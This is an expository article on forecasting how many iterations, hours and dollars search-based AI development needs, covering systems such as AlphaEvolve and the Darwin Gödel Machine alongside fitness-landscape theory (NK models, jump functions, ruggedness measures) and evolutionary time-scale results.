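# Forecasting how long search-based AI development takes

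## Search-based AI development and what a forecast of it predicts

Search-based AI development improves software, including AI software, by automated trial and selection. A program proposes candidates, a scoring procedure ranks them, the program keeps the better ones, and the cycle repeats. The candidates may be pieces of code, designs for neural networks, training recipes or whole AI agents (programs that let a language model run commands and edit files to complete a task). People who pay for such a search, or worry about what it might produce, want to know when it will reach a given level of performance. That depends on how many cycles it needs, which is hard to predict even in the simplest case.

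### The search loop

Most current systems follow the same cycle. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, set it out for searches in which a large language model, a program trained on text to write text and code, produces the candidates:

1. The operator supplies a starting population: hand-written candidates, candidates from the model, or just one program.
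2. The generator, meaning whatever proposes candidates, takes one or more parents from the population and produces offspring. In these systems the generator is a language model, and the parents' code goes into its prompt.
3. The evaluator, the procedure that gives each candidate its score, runs the offspring on a set of test cases.
4. The search program updates the population, usually by keeping the high scorers.
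5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until a stopping rule applies, such as a maximum number of cycles, a maximum number of requests to the model, or a score that counts as good enough.

One pass through steps 2 to 4 is an iteration. A run is one independent execution of the whole search from its starting point. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues kept a population of 20 and limited each run to 2,000 scored candidates.

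Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers its behaviour depends on. For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would reduce the error, and the training program nudges all the weights in those directions at once. A search over programs has no such direction to follow. *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) defines the task as finding the program *p* that maximises *R*(*p*), the evaluator's score, and lists how it differs from ordinary optimisation. Programs vary in length and structure, so there is no fixed set of dimensions to move along. The evaluator executes code and applies hard pass-or-fail constraints, so it has no derivative. The language model's own weights usually stay fixed, and only the material in its prompt changes between iterations.

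The direction of the search depends mostly on which programs it keeps. Jiang and colleagues tested this on five tasks. When they hid the numerical scores from the model but still showed it the best programs so far, the result on a black-box optimisation task fell from 2.642 to 2.578. The result was only 1.429 when they instead showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs with their scores visible. The other four tasks showed the same pattern.

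The two processes can also be nested, since scoring a candidate may involve training a network. The outer loop still improves only when it finds a better candidate, so its best-so-far curve, which plots the highest score found against iterations, can only stay flat or jump.

### From architecture search to self-modifying agents

Neural architecture search, which was established before language models could write useful code, applied this loop to the layout of neural networks, typically training each proposed network to score it. Language models widened the range of candidates to programs in general. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a pretrained model with a systematic evaluator. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve,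 also from Google DeepMind. The user supplies an evaluation function and a starting program, which can be as crude as functions that return constants. A controller then draws a parent and some other past programs from a database, the model writes an edit, the evaluator scores the edited program, and the result goes back into the database.

Novikov and colleagues compare the typical behaviour of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, needed evaluations of at most 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of samples from the language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, allows evaluations that last hours, and uses thousands of samples. The comparison is not controlled, but a change of that size within two years suggests that an iteration count from one system may not apply to the next. AlphaEvolve has since become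 a product, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* is written for outside developers.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the candidates are themselves AI agents. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite helps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The search began with one simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. At each iteration, the search program picked a parent from an archive of all earlier working agents, favouring high scorers with few offspring. A separate model read the logs of the parent's failures and suggested an improvement, which the parent wrote into its own code. The search program then tested the new agent on a coding benchmark and added it to the archive if it could still edit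 code.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Two iterations ran at a time, so each pair took roughly eight hours and each iteration cost about $275. These figures come from a single search that used a language model from October 2024 and never changed its weights, so they are weak evidence of what coding agents can do now. Later systems have changed the search itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by a measure taken over whole lineages of agents, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can also be modified.

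### Fitness landscape and time to target

A fitness landscape has three parts: a set of candidates, a rule for which candidates a search can reach in one step from any given candidate, and a score for each candidate. In a network of points and lines, one step is naturally adding or removing a line. There is no agreed measure of distance between programs, so Liu and colleagues call one program a neighbour of another if the language model produced it from the other. The landscape therefore depends partly on the model used. A search can stall, for instance at a local optimum, which is a candidate that scores higher than every candidate one step away.

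Write *B*(*t*) for the best score a run has found after *t* iterations, and *s* for the score that counts as success. The time to target is

*T* = min{ *t* : *B*(*t*) ≥ *s* },

the first iteration at which the best score is at or above the threshold. Because proposals involve chance, *T* differs from run to run, and a forecast of a search is properly a probability distribution over *T*. Some runs stop too early to reveal it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, for a target of 60%, shows only that *T* exceeds 80. Such a run is censored.

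The choice of score is one of two details of this definition that cause trouble in practice. Zhang and colleagues guided their search with a 50-task subset of Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent reached 38.0% on the subset and 30.7% on the full benchmark, so with a target of 35%, the search would count as a success on the subset but a failure on the full benchmark.

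The other is the unit of *t*. An iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine yields one new agent. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) evolves programs for hard problems in geometry and analysis, and each generation yields ten offspring, so 100 generations amount to about 1,000 proposals. Below, one iteration means one proposed candidate.

### Three separate unknowns

When a search will reach its target depends on whether the target is reachable at all, how many iterations it takes if so, and how long each iteration will take and how much it will cost. Evidence on one of these three questions often doesn't help answer the others.

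Sometimes a proof shows whether a target can be reached. In the second autocorrelation inequality, one of the problems Kravatskiy and colleagues worked on, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain ratio as large as possible. The ratio provably cannot exceed 1, so *T* is infinite for a target of 1.05. Their best value is 0.96258, which they got by running a hand-edited version of an evolved program from AlphaEvolve's earlier solution. It is not known whether 0.97 is possible, so a forecaster has to put a probability on it.

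A search can also fail to reach a target that exists. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on most of 67 mathematical problems, but fell short of constructions that people had already found on some others. Kravatskiy and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. They had a language model reproduce a known arrangement of 592 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central one. The model had the original article to work from, but it still took about 20 exchanges, and intermediate versions gave fewer than 100 valid spheres. A search that keeps what scores well would probably have discarded the idea long before it worked.

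### The simplest case: a constant chance of success

Suppose the target is reachable and every iteration has the same independent chance *p* of hitting it. Real searches seldom behave like this, since the chance usually changes as a run goes on, but the case shows how much uncertainty is left when everything else is known. The chance of still waiting after *t* iterations is

P(*T* > *t*) = (1 − *p*)^*t*,

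which makes *T* a geometric random variable with mean 1/*p*. Take *p* = 1/1000. The mean wait is 1,000 iterations. The median is the smallest *t* for which 0.999^*t* falls to one half or below, which is 693. The 95th percentile, by the same calculation with 0.05 in place of one half, is about 2,995, and the 5th percentile is 52. So a forecaster who knows *p* exactly, and has the right model, must still give a 90% interval whose top is nearly 58 times its bottom. More study of the search would not narrow that interval, because there is nothing left to learn about *p*.

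The mean is also a poor guide to a typical run. About 63% of runs finish by iteration 1,000, and the remaining 37% go on, some for a long time. A run that has failed 1,000 times still has, on average, another 1,000 iterations to go, so a long series of failures doesn't mean that success is due.

Doubt about whether the target is reachable affects the mean and upper percentiles much more than the median. If there is an 80% chance that the target is reachable with *p* = 1/1000 and a 20% chance that it is not reachable at all, the median rises from 693 to 981 iterations. But the mean becomes infinite, and there is no 95th percentile, because the chance of ever succeeding is only 80%. Forecasting only a finite expected time therefore means assuming that the target can be reached.

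### From iterations to calendar time

Converting a number of iterations into hours requires knowing how long each iteration takes, which depends heavily on the problem. A full ImprovEvolve run took Kravatskiy and colleagues roughly 10 hours to pack hexagons into a larger hexagon and roughly 40 hours on the autocorrelation inequality. Nearly all the difference comes from scoring. A packing of 11 hexagons has 33 adjustable numbers, while a candidate function for the inequality can have tens of thousands, and each program under test has to optimise over them repeatedly.

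The table shows the constant-chance forecast at both rates. A full run here is 100 generations, the length Kravatskiy and colleagues used when they repeated their runs to check robustness, so 1,000 proposals take 10 or 40 hours. The value *p* = 1/1000 is made up for the example.

| Point in the forecast | Iterations | At the hexagon rate | At the autocorrelation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 52 | 0.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
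| Median | 693 | 6.9 hours | 27.7 hours |
| Mean | 1,000 | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| 95th percentile | 2,995 | 30 hours | 120 hours |

A fixed rate is a simplification, because iterations grow longer as the search succeeds. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, every new agent was first tested on 10 tasks, those that passed were tested on 50 more, and on SWE-bench only the top performers went on to a total of 200. Better agents also tended to cost more to run. An operator who extrapolated from the first few iterations would therefore probably underestimate the total time. The choice of benchmark affects cost even more. Scoring an agent on 60 tasks cost Zhang and colleagues about $350 on SWE-bench and about $5 on Polyglot, where the agent ran on a cheaper model.

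A forecast of *T* leaves out the time spent preparing a problem before the loop starts. Georgiev and colleagues report that this usually takes up to a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

Running iterations in parallel shortens the wait, within limits. In the constant-chance case, 20 parallel proposals have a 1 − 0.999^20 chance, or about 2%, of producing a success in any given round. The mean wait drops from 1,000 rounds to about 50 and the 95th percentile from 2,995 to 150, while the total number of proposals hardly rises. In a real search, the total can rise more. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on an autocorrelation problem with 2 to 20 parallel threads, averaging over 100 runs at the low end and 10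 at the high end. With more threads, the search beat the previous best bound much sooner but used more model calls in total, probably because proposals in a real search build on earlier ones, and those generated at the same time cannot build on each other.

That dependence sets a minimum calendar time. Novikov and colleagues note that slow evaluations limit how many consecutive mutations a run can apply, and one of their matrix-multiplication programs needed 15 mutations. They also consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours scoring a single candidate. If 15 changes had to be made in sequence and each took 100 hours to score, the run would take at least 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. Splitting each evaluation across many machines would reduce that time, but starting more runs would only improve the odds that one of them finds the changes.

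## Ruggedness and how it affects a search

Earlier results do not affect the next iteration in the constant-chance case, but they do in most real searches. How much they help depends on how well a good candidate's score predicts its neighbours' scores. On a smooth landscape, neighbours have similar scores, so a search can follow small improvements towards large ones. On a rugged landscape, neighbours' scores are largely unrelated and there are usually many local optima. A search that accepts only single-step improvements stops at the first local optimum it reaches.

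### The NK model

In the late 1980s Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, devised a model whose ruggedness the user can set. A candidate has *N* parts, each with the value 0 or 1. Each part contributes to the score, and its contribution depends on its own value and on the values of *K* other parts. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* gives the score of a candidate *g* as the average of these contributions:

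*F*(*g*) = (1/*N*) × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*_N).

*An Analysis of Phase Transition in NK Landscapes* (Gao and Culberson, 2011) describes each contribution as a lookup table. A part's table has one entry for every combination of values that the part and its *K* partners can take, for 2^(*K*+1) in total. In Kauffman's version, every entry is a random number between 0 and 1. Two candidates are neighbours if they differ in exactly one part.

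With *N* = 20 there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, candidates. At *K* = 0 the parts do not interact, so 40 random numbers determine the landscape, and the best candidate takes the better value of each part. At *K* = 19 every contribution depends on all the parts, so changing any part redraws the entire score.

Between these extremes, a change to one part redraws that part's contribution and, on average, *K* others, and the rest stay as they were. Averaged over all landscapes with the same *N* and *K*, the correlation between neighbours' scores is the share of contributions that stay the same:

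1 − (*K* + 1)/*N*.

For 20 parts this gives 0.95 at *K* = 0, 0.75 at *K* = 4 and 0 at *K* = 19. Real biological landscapes seem to lie between these extremes. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues, 2017) cites several empirical studies in which the fully random case overestimates the ruggedness of measured landscapes.

### Short climbs and mediocre peaks

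The simplest search on such a landscape is an uphill walk. It tries neighbours of the current candidate, moves to a better one whenever it finds it, and stops when no neighbour is better.

At *K* = 0 there is only one local optimum, the best candidate overall. A random starting point has about half its parts right, so the walk takes about *N*/2 steps, or 10 for 20 parts. At *K* = *N* − 1, a candidate with 20 parts and its 20 neighbours have 21 independent random scores. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so the candidate is a local optimum with probability 1/21. The expected number of local optima is therefore 2^*N*/(*N* + 1), as *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) notes. For 20 parts, that is about 50,000.

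Walks on this landscape are short because, as *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* explains, each successful step roughly halves the share of candidates that are better than the current one. An average starting point has about 10 better neighbours out of 20. After one step about 5 are better, then 2 or 3, then 1, so the walk ends after about log₂ 20 ≈ 4 steps. By then the search has scored only a few dozen of the million candidates.

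At *K* = 19, an uphill walk reaches a peak about as good as the best of a few dozen random draws. With contributions between 0 and 1, the average score is 0.5. A typical local optimum is the best of 21 draws and scores about 0.62, while the best candidate on the whole landscape scores about 0.80. At *K* = 0 the best candidate scores only about 0.67, but an uphill walk always reaches it. So the rugged landscape contains much better candidates than the smooth one, but a simple search does worse on it.

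The gap between smooth and rugged landscapes grows with the number of parts. The smooth landscape's peak stays at about 0.67, but with 100 parts and *K* = 99, a typical local optimum scores about 0.57, because averaging over more random contributions pulls nearly all scores towards 0.5. Kauffman called this the complexity catastrophe.

Most problems of interest presumably have some interaction between their parts, but far from total interaction. Such problems can still have a very large number of peaks. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (2015) cites a proof that, when each part interacts with its nearest neighbours in the sequence, the average number of peaks grows exponentially with the number of parts, and faster for larger *K*. When *K* is small, the highest peaks lie close together and share many of their parts, so reaching one good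 peak helps a search find a better one. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) proves that when *N* and *K* are both large, many nearly best candidates lie far from each other. This makes it harder to find the very best candidate, but is less of a problem for a search with a slightly lower target, which could succeed in many separate regions.

All of this concerns searches that take small steps and use no information about a candidate except its score. A solver with access to the lookup tables can do much better. For *K* of 2 or more, deciding whether some candidate achieves a perfect score is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. But Gao and Culberson proved that one natural class of random cases is nearly always easy, because either some part can never make a full contribution, which makes a perfect score impossible, or the parts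 fall into small groups that a program can solve separately by brute force.

A search can reach a better result on a more rugged landscape. *On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes* describes NK landscapes on which selection favours an intermediate value of a trait instead of a high one. Favouring the intermediate value makes the landscape more rugged and the uphill walks shorter, but it raises the average fitness at equilibrium.

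### Plateaus, deception and size

A landscape can be hard to search without being rugged in Kauffman's sense. Suppose the task is to guess a 20-bit password, and every wrong guess scores 0. The landscape has one peak, and the rest is a plateau, a connected region of equal scores, so the scores don't show which way to search. Trying strings at random without repetition takes 524,288 guesses on average. *Effective Fitness Landscapes for Evolutionary Systems* uses this kind of landscape, called a needle in a haystack, to argue that the number of peaks is a poor measure of difficulty. Pass-or-fail tests can create the same problem in software, because a program with one remaining bug may score the same as a program that does nothing.

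Plateaus can also help, because a search that accepts equal scores can drift across one until it finds a way up. Yang and Scarpino (2022), in *A Family of Fitness Landscapes Modeled through Gene Regulatory Networks*, studied a model of how genes switch each other on. They proved that if the number of proteins that affect fitness is at most one more than the number of genes, a path on which fitness never falls leads from any network to the best one. The proof holds for any scoring rule, including very rugged ones. But it only shows that a path exists, and a search might take a very long time to find it.

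In a deceptive landscape, moving to better scores takes a search away from the target. In one example, a 20-bit string's score is its number of zeros, except that the all-ones string scores 21. Neighbouring strings, which differ in one bit, have scores that differ by one almost everywhere, so the landscape is smooth, and it has only two local optima. But a search that always moves to its best neighbour reaches the all-ones string from only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible starts, which are that string and the 20 strings with a single zero. From every other start, it ends at the all-zeros string. The sphere arrangement that Kravatskiy and colleagues had a language model rebuild may be a practical case, since its unfinished versions scored far below ordinary arrangements.

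Even the easiest landscape can take a long time to search if it is large. For example, a search could maximize the number of ones in a string of bits by flipping one randomly chosen bit at each iteration and keeping the result if it is better. From a random start, reaching all ones takes about 59 iterations for 20 bits and about 13.7 million for a million bits. The time is easy to forecast here because the search makes steady progress and slows down predictably.

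### The jump function

Theorists use the jump function to study what happens when a smooth slope ends just short of the target. Each candidate is a string of *n* bits, and its score rises with the number of ones up to *n* − *k*. Strings with more ones than that score badly, except for the string of all ones, which is the target. The slope ends at a local optimum, so the search must change the remaining *k* zeros to ones together.

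The usual search for this problem keeps one string. At each iteration it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. Take *n* = 100. Without a gap the search needs roughly 1,000 iterations. With a gap, it has to flip the *k* wrong bits and leave the other 100 − *k* alone, all in one iteration. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) gives the probability of doing so from the edge of the gap as

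(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−*k*) × *n*^(−*k*).

For *k* = 3 that is 0.99^97 divided by one million, or about 1 in 2.65 million. The wait at the edge is a constant-chance wait, as described earlier, so this number determines its mean and percentiles. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 iterations in 10 hours, the rate of the hexagon-packing runs.

| Gap width *k* | Mean wait (iterations) | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean wait in time |
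|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27,000 | 1,400 to 80,000 | 11 days |
| 3 | 2.65 million | 136,000 to 7.9 million | 3 years |
| 4 | 262 million | 13.5 million to 786 million | 300 years |

Widening the gap from 3 to 4 bits multiplies the expected wait by 99, because one more bit has to flip (probability 0.01) and one fewer has to stay the same (probability 0.99). The climb before the gap adds little to the total time. *An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2021) finds the same for a wider family of such functions, where the expected total time is roughly the wait to leave the local optimum.

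A forecaster who thinks the gap is 3 when it is 4 will therefore almost certainly be wrong, because the two 90% intervals do not overlap. Giving 3 and 4 equal odds produces a mean wait of about 133 million iterations and a median of about 9 million, but hardly any search finishes near that median. By iteration 9 million, about 97% of searches with a gap of 3 have finished, compared with only about 3% of those with a gap of 4. A forecaster who is unsure which gap applies should give a separate scenario for each.

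The best-so-far curve does little to distinguish them. In this example the search stalls at 97 ones or at 96, and anyone who knew the target had 100 could calculate how many were missing. In a real problem nobody knows how many changes are missing, and the curve only shows that improvement has stopped.

Changing the search can shorten the wait. The best flipping probability for a gap of width *k* is about *k*/*n*, according to *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (2017). Using 3/100 for a gap of 3 cuts the mean wait from 2.65 million to about 711,000 iterations, and using 4/100 for a gap of 4 cuts it from 262 million to about 20 million. The wider gap still takes 28 times as long, and the operator has to know the width to choose the probability. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* proposes drawing the probability at random from a distribution that sometimes produces very large changes. This gives a large part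 of the benefit even when the width is unknown.

Keeping a larger population does not help much by itself. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) reports that standard mutation-only searches take time of order *n*^*k* whatever the population size. Combining parts of two parents can be faster. *The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2019) cites one such method whose time grows as *n*^(*k*−1) log *n*, an improvement by a factor of order *n* / log *n*. Gap width is measured in the generator's own steps, so a generator that makes several coordinated changes at once faces narrower gaps on the same problem.

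Letting the search tune its own step size may make it perform worse. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) studied this in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, using digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Among 15 fixed mutation rates, the best was about 4.6 mutations per organism per generation, and populations kept at that rate reached an average log fitness of 14.45. Populations that could evolve their own rate reached an average log fitness of only 4.61 when they started above the best rate and 1.23 when they started below it. In both cases, their mutation rates fell far below the best rate.

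Clune and colleagues suspected that valleys in the landscape kept evolved mutation rates below the best fixed rate, and built simple landscapes to test this. The evolved rates were close to the best when there was no valley or only a narrow one. As the valley widened, the best fixed rate rose while the evolved rate fell. Most mutations do harm immediately, and the benefit of crossing a valley comes much later, so selection favours organisms that mutate less. An operator who adjusts a search according to its recent improvements could easily set the mutation rate too low for the same reason.

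### Measuring ruggedness

Since the shape of the landscape matters so much, a forecaster would like to measure it before committing to a long run. The standard measure uses a random walk, which moves from neighbour to neighbour without regard to score and records the scores *f*(*s*₁), *f*(*s*₂) and so on. The autocorrelation at lag *m* is the correlation between scores *m* steps apart. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) writes it as

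*ρ*(*m*) = ( E[*f*(*s*_t) *f*(*s*_(t+m))] − E[*f*(*s*_t)] E[*f*(*s*_(t+m))] ) / var(*f*(*s*_t)),

where E is an average over the walk. It also defines a correlation length, *τ* = −1/ln *ρ*(1), which is roughly the number of steps over which scores stay related. On a single *K* = 0 landscape with 20 parts, *ρ*(1) is 0.90 and *τ* is about 9.5 steps. (The earlier figure of 0.95 averages over many landscapes. On any one of them, a flip always swaps a part's better contribution for its worse one or the reverse, which lowers the correlation.) At *K* = 19 both are practically zero.

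*Set-based Multiobjective Fitness Landscapes* (2012) states the assumptions behind these numbers. The correlation length presumes that correlation falls exponentially with distance, and one walk represents the landscape only if the landscape looks statistically the same everywhere. The second assumption fails badly in the examples above. On the deceptive 20-bit landscape, *ρ*(1) is 0.90, the same as on a landscape where the scores lead straight to the target. On the 100-bit jump function, it is 0.98 with a gap of 3, a gap of 4 or no gap at all. A random walk spends its time among strings with about 50 ones, and fewer than one string in 10^24 has 97 or more, so the walk never comes near the gap, which determines how long the search takes. On the password landscape, a walk that misses the target records only zeros, so the formula divides zero by zero.

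Autocorrelation also doesn't capture all the structure of NK landscapes. In Kauffman's original model it depends only on *N* and *K*, but Hwang and colleagues show that the number of peaks and the availability of uphill paths also depend on which parts interact with each other. Two landscapes with the same autocorrelation can therefore differ in how easily a search gets stuck.

Text candidates have no natural random walk, so researchers usually compare scores with distance in an embedding, a set of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The result depends on which texts they compare. In *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, Hintze (2025) scored about 2,000 prompts that told a language model to find errors in statements. The first 1,024 covered every combination of ten error types in a fixed template, and another 1,000 came from a procedure that rewarded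 novelty. In the first set, the correlation between scores fell steadily with distance, as on a smooth landscape. In the second, it peaked at intermediate distances, which Hintze reads as a sign of a rugged landscape with structure at several scales. Both sets used the same task and model, but they covered different distances, 0.002 to 0.385 and 0.102 to 1.225 respectively, so they partly describe different regions.

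Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, studied prompts from three optimisation tasks. The prompts formed clusters, one for each search strategy, and differences in the clusters' average scores produced spurious negative correlations. The team switched to the semivariogram, a measure from geology that takes half the average squared difference in score between pairs of prompts at a given distance, and so needs no overall average. By this measure, scores on a task of classifying financial terms stayed related over almost four times the distance found on the other two tasks, writing financial formulas and operating apps.

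This difference did not predict which search method would win. The formula and app tasks were equally rugged, but a method in which agents analyse errors by running code did best on formulas, and a genetic algorithm did best on apps. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the type of error matters more than ruggedness. The evidence for this is thin, because each method had only three runs and the winner led the runner-up by about one percentage point or less. On the app task, the lead was about one test item out of 168. It is safer to conclude that all three methods did about equally well on every task, despite the fourfold difference in measured smoothness.

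Fitness–distance correlation is meant to detect deception. It is the correlation, across a sample of candidates, between their scores and their distances to the nearest best candidate. When higher scores are better, a value near −1 is ideal, because scores rise as the target gets closer. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (2009) gives the usual cut-offs, which class a landscape as easy at −0.15 or below, deceptive at 0.15 or above, and hard in between. In a random sample from the deceptive 20-bit landscape, the value is almost exactly +1, so the measure detects the deception that autocorrelation misses.

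It fails on the jump function, though. A random sample contains no strings from the gap, so the function gets a value of −1, the best possible rating, even though solving it may take 262 million iterations. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) raises a more basic objection for forecasters: the calculation requires the location of the best candidate, so it cannot predict how hard that candidate will be to find. Substituting the best candidate found so far only shows how hard it would be to find that one again.

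Local-optima networks describe how the peaks connect, with each node representing a local optimum. To compute the links, a program starts at one optimum, makes a random change of a fixed size, climbs uphill again and records where it ends. The weight of a link is the share of attempts from the first optimum that end at the second. Unlike the two correlation measures, the network shows whether a search can move between peaks towards better ones or keeps returning to the same few.

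With 20 parts, a program can examine every candidate and build the complete network. With 100 parts there are about 10^30 candidates, so the program has to work from a sample. Optima that many starting points lead to are more likely to appear in that sample. On the deceptive 20-bit landscape, a thousand random climbs would have about a 98% chance of missing the target. If they did, the sampled network would have a single node and the problem would look solved.

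### Ruggedness in language-model-driven search

Liu and colleagues ran their 2,000-candidate searches on six algorithm-design tasks with six language models. The landscapes were rugged with many peaks, especially on combinatorial problems, where the task is to find the best arrangement of a set of items. They also found no funnel, meaning that peaks did not broadly tend to improve towards a single region.

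The distribution of scores differed by task. When the model designed heuristics, which are quick rules for finding good but not perfect solutions, many programs clustered at high scores. In symbolic regression, where the goal is a formula that fits data, good programs were few and scattered. For tasks like heuristic design, a forecaster should probably expect fast early progress, but how long it will then take to beat the cluster is hard to predict. For tasks like symbolic regression, even reaching a moderate target may depend on finding one of the few good programs.

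The peaks are harder to interpret. In the NK model with 20 parts, a candidate is a local optimum only if all 20 of its neighbours score lower. Liu and colleagues count only parent–child links from the search. If each program has one parent, the average program in a run has about one recorded offspring, although the model could have written many others. A program with no better offspring on record may be a real peak, or the search may have tried to improve it only once. The links are also concentrated around high scorers, because the search selects them as parents.

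All six models date from April 2025 or earlier. The peaks may well differ in number and position with a current model, so a forecaster would need to collect new parent–child data before relying on these results.

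## How long a search can take

On the 100-bit jump function, widening the gap by one bit made the wait 99 times as long. Larger candidates can have a similar effect, because a longer program has more parts that can be wrong. Growth is polynomial if, for example, a search takes *n*² iterations for candidates with *n* parts, so that doubling *n* makes it four times as long. Growth is exponential if, for example, the search takes 2^*n* iterations, so that adding a single part doubles the time. A search with exponential growth may do well on small versions of a problem and have no chance on the full one, so a forecaster who extrapolates from small cases has to know which kind of growth applies.

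### A target in a flat landscape

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked how long evolution takes to discover a new biological function. The candidates in their model are strings of *L* letters from a four-letter alphabet, like DNA, and each step changes one letter. The target is a broad peak containing every string that differs from a central string in at most a fraction *c* of its positions. The rest of the landscape is flat, so the search drifts at random until it enters the peak.

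The time this takes depends on whether *c* is at least 3/4. From a string with *i* wrong letters, *i* of the possible single-letter changes correct a letter and 3(*L* − *i*) spoil one. These numbers are equal when three quarters of the letters are wrong, as they are on average in a random string. Drift therefore tends to bring the search closer to the centre when more letters than that are wrong, and to push it away when fewer are. If the peak extends to at least three quarters of the positions, the search drifts into it and the expected time grows no faster than *L*², but for any narrower peak the expected time grows exponentially with *L*.

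In their supplement, *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, Chatterjee and colleagues extrapolate the expected number of steps from calculations on shorter strings.

| Width of the peak *c* | 100 letters | 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 5.9 × 10^170 |
| 1/2 | 74 million | 1.3 × 10^65 |
| 3/4 | 183 | 2,666 |

With *c* = 1/2, each extra letter increases the expected time by only about 16%, but 900 extra letters increase it from 74 million steps to about 10^65. By comparison, bacteria have had at most about 10^14 generations since life began.

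Chatterjee and colleagues tried several ways of making the problem easier. One was to add a slope around the peak, where fitness rises with each correct letter. This does not help if the slope starts too close to the peak. With 1,000 letters, a population of 1,000 and a slope that begins when half the letters are correct, the search still takes about 10^65 steps, because it has to find the foot of the slope by chance. By their formula, scattering a trillion targets at random, with *c* = 1/2, would still give an expected time of at least 10^42 steps. Combining parts of two parents shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to *L*, which makes little difference to a search of 10^65 steps.

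The argument's weak point is the flat landscape. To apply the model to a rugged landscape, Chatterjee and colleagues raise every hill below the target level to the height of the highest one, which removes all the places where a search could get stuck. They treat the result as a lower bound on the real search time. But levelling the hills also removes any upward trend towards the target that a real search could follow.

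A fairly small bias toward correct changes can greatly shorten a search. Suppose each correcting change is *w* times as likely as each spoiling one, at every distance from the target. The balance point then moves from 3/4 to 3/(3 + *w*), and the supplement proves the same threshold for a fitness slope that spans the whole space. At *w* = 2 the balance point is 3/5, and a search for the *c* = 1/2 peak with 1,000 letters takes roughly 10^11 steps instead of 10^65. At *w* = 3 the balance point reaches the edge of the peak and the time becomes polynomial. The bias could come from selection or from the generator. For example, a language model that proposes a correct change somewhat more often than chance could make an infeasible search feasible. A small error in estimating *w* could therefore throw off a forecast of the search time by dozens of orders of magnitude.

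### Nearby starts and repeated attempts

The expected time remains exponential even when a search starts a few steps from the target. With 1,000 letters and *c* = 1/2, a search that starts with 501 wrong letters is one step outside the peak. From there, 501 possible changes lead into the peak and 1,497 lead away from it. About a third of runs enter the peak almost immediately. The others drift out to about 750 wrong letters and then take the full search time, so the mean over all runs is still close to 10^65 steps.

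In this example, hardly any of the runs that anyone would see finish take close to the mean time. Chatterjee and colleagues remark in the supplement that discovery times cluster closely around their mean, which cannot be right here. The remark is also doubtful for distant starts, because they estimate the chance of success within *b* steps as *b*/*d* when the mean, *d*, is much larger than *b*. That formula describes a wait with a constant chance of success at each step, and such waits vary too widely to cluster around their mean.

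Running many searches at once fails if they all start far from the target. Chatterjee and colleagues consider 10^24 independent searches of 10^14 generations each, again with 1,000 letters and *c* = 1/2. The chance that any of them succeeds is less than 1 in 10^26. More generally, they prove that if a single search takes exponential time from a distance of 3*L*/4 or more, no polynomial number of searches will find the target in polynomial time with a reasonable probability.

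Repeatedly restarting the search near the target does work. Chatterjee and colleagues call this regeneration, and suggest that evolution does it by repeatedly duplicating a gene that already does something similar. If every new start is *k* changes from the target, then *L* × (4*L*)^*k* starts are enough to make success almost certain. This number is polynomial in *L* as long as *k* stays fixed, but it can still be large. For 1,000 letters and *k* = 5, it is about 10^21.

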